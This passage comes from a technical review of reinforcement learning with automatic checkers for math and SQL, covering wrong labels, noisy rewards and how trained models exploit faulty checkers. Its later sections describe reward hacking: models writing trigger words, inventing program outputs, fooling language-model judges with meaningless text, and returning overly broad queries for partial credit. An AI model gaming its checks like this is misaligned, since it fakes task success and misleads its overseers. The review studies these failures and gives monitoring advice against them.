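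*Noise-corrected GRPO* takes a similar approach, estimating how often rewards flip and then removing the resulting bias. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in math with learned reward models, whose error rates were estimated from labelled examples.

Both methods assume that one pair of error rates describes the whole dataset. Wrong reference answers badly violate this assumption, because the checker rejects every correct output on problems with a wrong reference and none on the others.

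### A "wrong" dataset that was partly right

Zhu and Kang tested wrong reference answers in math and SQL. In math, they started from a dataset by Shao and colleagues, who had reported that training on entirely wrong labels came within 5% of training on correct ones. Shao and colleagues had used answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker marked as wrong. The checker had rejected some correct answers (false negatives), so the dataset included correct labels.

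Zhu and Kang first looked at 20 of the labels and found that 8 were correct. They then cleaned the whole set in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, in case the original reference was incomplete.
2. Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong label with each answer on the list.
3. GPT-5 judged the labels that Math-Verify had not matched, to catch differences in notation.
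4. The researchers inspected samples of 100 by hand and revised the instructions to GPT-5 until a new sample contained no mistakes.

Removing 16.4% of the labels left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. Based on the final sample of 100, the judge's error rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. Of the first 20 labels, 40% were correct, which is a little odd, but a sample that small can be misleading.

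They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on clean labels, on labels verified to be wrong, and with a "format reward" that accepted any output containing a box. The model trained on wrong labels scored lower than the one trained on clean labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. It did no better than the model trained with the format reward, and several points worse on some tests, so it could have gained at least as much just by learning to box its answers.

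Fewer wrong labels did less damage, but the researchers found no harmless amount. The average loss in test score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. On AIME, the average solution shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932. With one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong labels did slightly better than the untrained model, but with several attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower.

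The wrong labels were easy for the model to match because they came from its own mistakes. During training, it earned 149% more reward on them than another copy of the model earned on the clean labels, so a rising reward curve would have looked like success.

Random labels did far more harm. Replacing references with unrelated answers, such as random integers from 1 to 1,000, reduced accuracy to 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This is surprising because a model will rarely match a random integer, and a group with no accepted output produces no update. The rare accidental matches may have caused the drop. In a group of 16, a single accepted output gets an advantage of about +3.9, the largest possible, and with random labels, that output would nearly always be wrong.

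Changing the training algorithm didn't help much. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO on data with half the labels wrong. These included DAPO's algorithm and the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, which Zhu and Kang supplied with the true noise rates. None of the variants gained more than 2 points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on clean data.

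### The same questions with corrected SQL

The SQL experiment uses real annotation mistakes. Zhu and Kang took their sample of 600 BIRD training items, 62% of which had needed correction, and trained each of five models (32 to 685 billion parameters) once on the original items and once on the corrected ones. Training ran for ten passes with 16 queries per question. The reward was 1 for a matching result, 0 for a different one and −1 for an output without the required answer tags.

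Training on the corrected items gave all five models higher accuracy than training on the uncorrected ones. The gains were 5.7 to 12.1 points, or about 28 to 60 more correct answers on the 498 BIRD test questions. Another team had corrected 161 of those questions, so errors in the test shouldn't favour either training set. The forward correction again failed to help consistently. It left the models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind clean training, and one model did much worse with it than with no correction.

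The two runs are good evidence about wrong gold queries because they share the same 600 items, models and checker. But each run made ten passes over the items, so every error could do harm ten times, and it is unclear whether a larger dataset would dilute the errors. Zhu and Choi later found larger gains with about 2,500 cleaned items, though they also changed other parts of the reward.

A flawed item can still give many outputs the right reward, so the drop in accuracy can't be converted into a drop per wrong reward. For the same reason, the drop in SQL accuracy doesn't show that SQL training is more sensitive to errors than math training.

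### Why random flips do less harm

Other researchers have found that training can tolerate many wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped. With no rewards flipped, it reached 75.85%. With 50% flipped, where J is 0, the model learned nothing.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks and flipped the rewards of whole groups, with a new random draw each time. Flip rates of up to 20% lowered the score by less than 1 point, and a rate of 30% lowered it by about 2 points.

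Flipping all the rewards in a group together is a mild form of noise. If all eight outputs are wrong, this turns eight zeros into eight ones, and every advantage stays at 0. Flipping only one reward in that group gives a wrong output an advantage of +2.65. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points in an earlier version of the same experiments.

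A wrong label pushes the model in the same direction every time training visits the problem, whereas random flips affect only some visits. If training visits a problem ten times and flips the rewards for its group of answers with a probability of 20% each time, about eight visits push the model towards the correct answer and two push it away. A wrong label also rewards one particular wrong answer, so the model can settle on it, while a flip rewards all the wrong answers alike. These two differences explain most of the disagreement between the claims that imperfect rewards are good enough and that noisy data is destructive. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion.

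The effect of a wrong label should also depend on whether the model ever gives that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested this with 800 math problems and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In one set of runs, they replaced correct labels with text that the model would almost never write. Every answer is then marked wrong, so the model learns nothing from the problem. In the other set, they replaced correct labels with wrong answers that the model was producing at the time. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on six math tests. The untrained model scored 24.8.

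| Share of wrong labels | Answers the model never gives | Wrong answers the model does give |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Reachable wrong answers were worse at every level, and at 90% they left the model below its starting point, but in the middle of the table the two kinds differ by less than 2 points. The difference was larger on tests outside mathematics, where the averages at 50% were 49.1 with reachable wrong answers and 57.2 with the other kind. The experiment is also harsher than ordinary annotation errors, because the researchers kept choosing wrong labels that the model could reach. It is unclear how often models' queries return the same results as BIRD's wrong gold queries, and therefore whether those errors mislead the model or only make the question useless for training.

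Yang and colleagues also found that, with half the labels wrong, the model's most common answers at first became more accurate even on the mislabelled problems, because what it learned from correctly labelled problems carried over. The formula for a single problem can't show this effect. They used it to repair labels during training, replacing a label with the model's most common answer once that answer had stayed the same and grown more frequent. At 50% noise, the repair raised the average from 36.1 to 44.9 for unreachable labels and from 35.5 to 41.9 for reachable ones. It may have helped because, unlike the forward correction, it changes individual labels.

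The effect of wrong labels depends on the model and the subject as well as the type of noise. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also replaced correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which by the argument above should be the harmful kind of noise. Qwen models still improved in math and science with up to 70% of labels wrong. Llama models deteriorated in those subjects when 50% or more of the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

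Part of this conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that Qwen kept its gains over the untrained model, while Zhu and Kang emphasise the loss compared with clean data. Both can be true, as in the table above, where training with 70% reachable wrong labels leaves the model 10 points above its starting score but well below its score with 10% unreachable ones.

The rest seems to depend on the model. Llama's training reward in math was nearly the same at every noise level, so the model fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues link this to reasoning that doesn't support the final answer. When they trained a small Llama model further on mathematical text and worked reasoning before reinforcement learning, it improved even when 70% of the labels were wrong.

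Qwen's results also need some caution because even random rewards can improve its scores. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, against 29.1 for correct rewards, while other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One possibility is memorisation. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Any reward may look useful on a test that the model has partly seen. Zhu and Kang also included AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which appeared after the model, so their math result doesn't rest on MATH-500 alone.

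### Errors that never change the result

Some SQL errors don't change the query's result, so a stricter comparison of results can't catch them. The query for the question about female students contained a needless join but returned the right count, so the reward didn't reflect the error. Nair and colleagues call this reward blindness and state it as a theorem.

A reward's sensitivity to an error is the difference between the average reward of queries with the error and that of queries without it. If the difference is zero, both averages equal the overall average. Training subtracts the overall average from each query's reward to get its advantage, so queries with and without the error both have an average advantage of 0. Training then doesn't systematically push the error's frequency up or down.

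For example, suppose four queries have the right filter and four have the wrong one, and two in each group contain the needless join. Queries with the right filter get a reward of +1, and the others get −1. The average reward is 0 both with and without the join, so training will correct the filter but won't discourage the join.

The theorem doesn't imply that the join stays equally common. If three of the four queries with the right filter happened to contain the join, and only one of the others did, queries with the join would average +0.5. Training would then make needless joins more common, just because they occurred alongside correct filters.

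Nair and colleagues checked the theorem by simulation. They trained no language model. Their "policy" consists of two adjustable probabilities, one for a filter error, which starts at 30%, and one for a join error, which starts at 20%. They updated both with GRPO, using 16 groups of eight per step:

- When join errors never changed the result, their rate was still 20% after 2,000 steps, while filter errors had fallen to 0.4%.
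- When 30% of join errors changed the result, the rate fell to 5.4% after 500 steps.
- When the reward also included a term for detected errors, the rate fell to 2.1% in the same time, or 3.3% with unreliable detectors.

The simulation confirms the algebra, but it assumes that the two errors are independent. In a language model, both depend on the same weights, so a model that learns to avoid needless joins where they spoil the result may also drop them where they don't, much as Yang and colleagues' model improved on mislabelled problems. Training a real model with and without the extra term would show how much the reward's failure to detect these harmless joins still matters.

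The theorem covers two different situations in SQL. Some queries match the gold result only because of the rows in one database. The example with the needless join may be one of them. If a student takes two courses, the join lists that student twice, and the count changes unless the query counts distinct students. A reward that uses better test data or a solver can catch such errors. Other queries return the right result on every valid database and are only slower or harder to maintain. Comparing results can't detect these, so a developer who wants to discourage them has to reward speed or structure separately.

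## When can a model learn to exploit the checker?

If a checker accepts a random 5% of wrong answers, the model can't raise that share, and the errors mostly just slow training. Suppose instead that the checker accepts every output containing a certain word, and 5% of wrong outputs contain it. The measured error rate is still 5%, but the model can exploit this error. It already writes the word often enough for training to reinforce it, so it can learn to write the word every time, and the checker will then accept every output.

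### A checker that pays for a word

Egashira and colleagues tested this distinction on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can grade these perfectly, so the researchers could add one known fault at a time to the checker and still track the model's true accuracy. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, using four outputs for each of 64 new problems at every step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 fresh problems after training.

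| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong outputs | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct outputs | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct outputs that contain `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

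The random errors mostly delayed training, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its correct outputs. The fault that penalized a LaTeX symbol did almost no lasting damage because the models stopped writing it.

The two words had very different effects. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then solved the problem much as before. Once nearly every output contained it, nearly all rewards were 1 and nearly all advantages were 0, so learning plateaued. Qwen had not learned to solve the problems reliably, but given 16 attempts at each, it still got 90.0% of them right at least once, compared with 91.0% after training with the perfect checker.

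With "python", the models wrote out a short program and then made up its output, since they couldn't run it. Training reinforced this habit until they almost never gave a right answer. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model also plateaued and then collapsed.

### How common the trigger is, and how well it pays

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases, one training run for each, to find out why some runs plateau and others collapse. Before training, they measured how often each phrase appeared and its "conditional advantage", the average advantage that outputs containing the phrase would get from a perfect checker. Suppose two of four outputs are correct, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If a phrase appears in both correct outputs and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33.

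| Phrase that always earned the reward | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases associated with correct solutions led to a plateau. "Reason step by" was common and associated with wrong answers, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was rarer and gradually disappeared during training, even though the faulty checker rewarded it whenever it appeared. The model probably learned to solve the problems before it had written the phrase often enough to learn that the checker rewarded it.

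A model can learn to exploit a fault that doesn't always give a reward, but the chance of reward has to be high. When the "python" fault gave a reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the fault, and training went almost as well as with the perfect checker.

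The average rewards may explain this. An output with an invented result is almost never right, so its average reward is about 0.5 if the faulty checker rewards such outputs half the time. An ordinary solution's average reward is about 0.2 at the start, when the models are right about 20% of the time, but it rises above 0.5 once they are right more than half the time. If the checker always rewards invented results, ordinary solutions can never get a higher average reward than invented ones. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be the reason, because conditional advantage uses the perfect checker's rewards and doesn't depend on how often the faulty checker rewards invented results.

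Whether a model learns to exploit a fault also depends on the starting model. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the same fault had no effect on it.

### What string rules and tolerances leave open

Few wrong answers can exploit string rules. A wrong answer passes only if the clean-up rules turn it into the same text as the reference, and a model that can produce that text can usually produce the correct answer. Still, under the DAPO text comparison, a model asked for both x and y could earn the full reward by working out only y. Under symbolic comparison, a model asked to expand (x + 1)² could earn it by copying the expression unchanged. Both cases are hypothetical, but they are worth looking for because each would earn the reward every time on problems of its type.

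Numeric tolerances are easier to exploit. In the arithmetic experiments, a checker that accepted approximate answers was accepting nearly all wrong outputs by about step 50. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting errors on only one side of the right answer. This halves the range of wrong answers that pass and lowers the error rate at the start, but it made the results worse, apparently because it pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

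For the instruction-trained Qwen model, accuracy eventually fell at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 0.0001, where it levelled off. The same relative tolerance let the SymPy chain in Xin's audit accept off-by-one answers. If the right answer is 1043.9201, this tolerance allows an error of about 0.10, so most of the decimal places don't matter.

### Learning where to put the answer

Training against a strict extractor teaches a model where to write its answer, which can look like better reasoning if the test uses a similar extractor. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, October 2026) measures how much of the improvement outside mathematics comes from this. It compares released models from before and after reinforcement learning on math, using three collections of multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Lyu scored each set of outputs twice, once with extractors copied from public code,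 most of which check the answer box first, and once with a single extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer in the box or in the text.

In one example, the original model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model boxes the letter B. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes gives credit just to the trained model. On 500 science questions, the trained model scored 30.6 points higher than the original with that extractor and 9.8 points higher with Lyu's.

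Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points when measured with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's. Lyu calculates that 82% of the reported gain came from a change of format. The figure was 77% when language models read a sample of the outputs instead, and still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

The result depends heavily on the models and the extractor. For one 32-billion-parameter pair, only 2.1% of the gain came from format, because the original model already boxed its answers when asked and the trained model nearly always did too. With an extractor that also looks for letters in the text, format accounted for 56% of the gain. All four smaller pairs come from one family of releases. Lyu also generated the outputs with new prompts, so the 82% can't be applied to those models' published scores. On the math tests, the models boxed nearly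 all their answers before and after training, and box-only extractors showed almost no format gain.

The boxed answers that earned credit were correct, so this isn't exploitation in the strict sense. Adapting to notation could become an exploit when there is no reference answer, because FREIA can give a higher reward to a rare way of writing the same number. Extractors can also reward format alone if the designer allows it. Lyu cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which a reward for merely producing a box raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers.

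### Do SQL models seek out coincidences?

Strict execution match rewards any query that returns the right rows. To exploit this, a model would need a kind of wrong query that earns reward on many questions. Leaving out a filter can return the right rows when the database has only one Katy, but the same omission won't reliably work on other questions. In ReViSQL's pilot run, VeriEQL found that 32.8% of rewarded queries were not equivalent to the gold query. This suggests that coincidental matches are common, but not that the model had learned to look for them.

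The simplest exploit would be a query that returns a fixed value. For the question about how many customers have placed an order, a hypothetical `SELECT 2` would return the right number on the two-row table without reading it. If 5% of a dataset's questions had the answer 2, this query would get an average reward of 0.05, far less than the "python" fault, which gave a reward half the time and went unexploited. Fixed values would be rewarded more often if most questions shared a few results, such as yes, no or an empty table.

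Models have done something similar on logic puzzles. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark where the task was to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels that the rule predicted. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In SQL, the equivalent query would spell out the answer's values. A model that writes only one query would have to guess them, but one that can explore the database first could look them up and copy them into its final query.

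Scores in *Progress-SQL* give some indirect evidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored several systems built on the same 7-billion-parameter coding model, both on Spider's original databases and on the stricter test suites, which use many databases. They trained their own versions of two earlier systems, SQL-R1 and SQL-Trail. SQL-Trail revises its queries over several turns. The last column is calculated from the other two.

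| System | Original databases | Test suites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 79.7 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| SQL-R1 | 81.8 | 67.6 | 14.2 |
| SQL-Trail | 85.6 | 77.4 | 8.2 |
| Progress-SQL | 87.1 | 80.9 | 6.2 |

SQL-R1 scores 2.1 points higher than the original model on the ordinary check but 6.2 points lower on the stricter one. The gap between the two checks is also much wider for SQL-R1 than for the original model on two reworded versions of Spider. A model that had learned to exploit coincidences would produce this pattern.

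But I would not put much weight on one retrained model, and there are more ordinary explanations. The model may have picked up a single habit that its reward didn't penalise, such as leaving out DISTINCT, which Chen and colleagues saw in a model they trained with execution match. Zhang and colleagues don't analyse the gap. Reading the queries that passed on the original databases but failed on the test suites would show which explanation is right.

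### Partial credit is riskier

A clear case of exploitation in SQL occurred when the reward gave credit for partly correct results. In *Reinforcing Code Generation*, Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, SQLCoder and CodeGemma, to answer questions about athletes and their medals. A query lost 100 points if it failed to run and earned 1 if it ran. It could earn up to 100 more for overlap between its result and the right answer, and another 1,000 for an exact match.

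During training, CodeGemma began to write very broad queries. For a question about which city a badminton player had won the most medals in, it used `SELECT *`, which returns every column, and fetched all of her medals along with the cities, tournaments and formats. The result included the right city, so the query earned 101 points. The same query worked for other athletes with only the name changed, which made it an easy and reliable trigger across many questions.

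Despite its size, the exact-match bonus does little to prevent this, because the group formula removes most of its effect. Kulkarni and Srikumar compared only two queries per question. When the two rewards differ, the query with the higher reward always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference. A broad query that scored 101 points therefore gained as much against a near miss as a correct query scoring 1,101 would have. The bonus made a difference only when one of the two queries was exactly right.

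CodeGemma's exact-match accuracy barely changed, from 49.48% to 49.65%, although far fewer of its queries failed to run. Its overlap score on the test questions also barely changed, so broad queries can't have become the norm in the version the researchers tested. They chose that version for its performance on separate development questions, which may have excluded versions that wrote broad queries more often. They don't report how often the model wrote such queries during training.

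SQLCoder was trained with the same reward but didn't develop the habit of writing broad queries. Its accuracy rose from 31.49% to 49.83%. It rose by nearly as much on tables where the researchers had changed details such as years and medals, so the model hadn't simply memorised answers. The paper doesn't explain why the two models differed, but CodeGemma may have written broad queries more often before training.

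A model can use this exploit on an overlap score if extra rows and columns don't lower the score. REX, the comparison in DualSQL, penalizes them. Zhang and colleagues list other kinds of partial credit in use, including credit for naming the same tables and columns as the gold query or for sharing pairs of adjacent words with it. A model could in principle earn this credit without answering the question.

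Progress-SQL gives the model up to four turns during training, with hints based on the gold query after each wrong attempt. A correct query earns 2 points on the first turn and half as much on any later turn, and the model can earn up to 1 point more for improving on its first attempt. In a test without this halving, a correct query earned 2 points on any turn, so the model could earn more by starting with a bad query and improving it with the hints than by being right immediately. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on BIRD with a single attempt and no hints fell to 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the untrained model and 64.3% for the full method.

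### Language models as math checkers

The main alternative to rules in math is to have another language model compare the answer with the reference. Huang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR problems. The model averaged 41.0% on six math tests before training and 55.0% after training with Math-Verify alone. When a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model rechecked the answers Math-Verify rejected, the average after training was 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer.

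They then fine-tuned the small judge, which raised its recall on answers that Math-Verify had rejected from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training iterations, the reward shot up while the true success rate fell. The model had learned that the judge would accept a single stray symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. The best checkpoint from this run scored 55.6%, barely above the score with the rules alone, and later checkpoints were worse.

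The original judge wasn't exploited this way during training, although it also accepted many meaningless answers when the researchers tested it directly. They suspect that the model they were training wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. A judge that works in one training run may therefore still be unsafe to use with a stronger model. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of ten runs with a language-model judge in which five collapsed, mostly because the model fell back on empty answers.

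Judges that give a verdict without writing their reasoning held up better. When Huang and colleagues trained with one called xVerify, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the true success rate throughout. They suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. The training result comes from one run with one judge, but it agrees with their direct tests, where xVerify almost never accepted the meaningless answers.

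Whether a judge is worth using depends on how hard the answers are to compare. In a March 2026 paper, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, using three checkers with each. DeepScaleR has mostly numerical answers, while the answers in their own Principia Collection are objects such as matrices and piecewise functions. The table gives the average score across their tests, on which the untrained model scored 13.31.

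| Checker used in training | DeepScaleR | Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier, a fine-tuned 1.5B judge | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a general model | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of checker changed the score by less than 2 points with easy answers and by 22 points with complicated ones. Training on the complicated answers with the small judge left the model worse than before, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5% to 0.42%. Exploitation is a plausible cause, since Huang and colleagues found the same judge easy to fool, but Aggarwal and colleagues don't report a true success rate during training that would confirm it.

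The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, may have had an advantage here because it also produced the reference answers in the Principia Collection. But the model trained with it also improved from 12.5% to 22.7% on AIME, whose reference answers come from the competition.

### When false positives do little harm

A checker can accept many wrong outputs without the model learning to exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi) studies short programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. Training with the leaky tests raised the reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate tasks changed by only 0.20. The number of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 training steps.

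This is good evidence that false positives don't always lead to serious problems. The leaks were probably too specific to learn from, because a wrong program that passes one task's tests has little in common with one that passes another's. Many coincidental matches in SQL are similarly specific, because they depend on the contents of a particular database. Others, such as those caused by ignoring duplicates, recur across databases and are closer to the "Certainly" fault. To tell the two kinds apart, a developer needs to look at what the wrongly accepted outputs have in common, because the error rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

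### What to monitor

The most useful safeguard is to run a stricter check alongside the reward, on outputs from the current model. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the new answers. Old outputs can't replace new ones because they may not show exploits the model has learned since. For example, the fine-tuned judge looked better than its predecessor on a fixed set of answers because that set didn't include the meaningless text the model later learned to write.

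For SQL, the stricter check can be a set of test databases or a solver. Zhong and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds per question for Spider's test suites. At that rate, 1,000 queries would take about 73 minutes on one processor, and many can run at once. For math, the stricter check can be a stronger language model, and people can read a sample of the disagreements. A second extractor is also worth running to catch changes of format.

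Comparing the two averages isn't enough, because opposite errors can cancel. If a is the true share of correct outputs, then

average reward − a = (1 − a) × FP − a × FN

With a = 0.5 and both error rates at 10%, the difference is 0 even though the checker misjudges one output in ten. The log should therefore have separate counts for wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs. A steady rate of false acceptances may be harmless, as with the leaky tests, but a rising rate suggests that the model has found something to exploit.

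Developers can spot some warning signs without a second checker, such as a sudden jump in reward or a growing share of groups in which every output gets full marks. In SQL, they can easily count queries that use `SELECT *`, return far more columns than the gold query, or read no table. In math, they can track how often outputs share the same opening words or contain almost no working.

The stricter check can also be part of the reward, but this may not undo an exploit the model has already found. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on every tenth step, training was mostly delayed where it had plateaued before. They had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse, and in most cases the models still kept producing the trigger. The model can also learn to exploit faults in any check used for the reward, so monitoring then needs another check that training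 doesn't use.

A developer can do much of this work before training by sampling outputs from the starting model, collecting the wrong ones that the checker accepts, and looking for features that recur across problems. In the leaky-test study, 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict which tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false acceptances.
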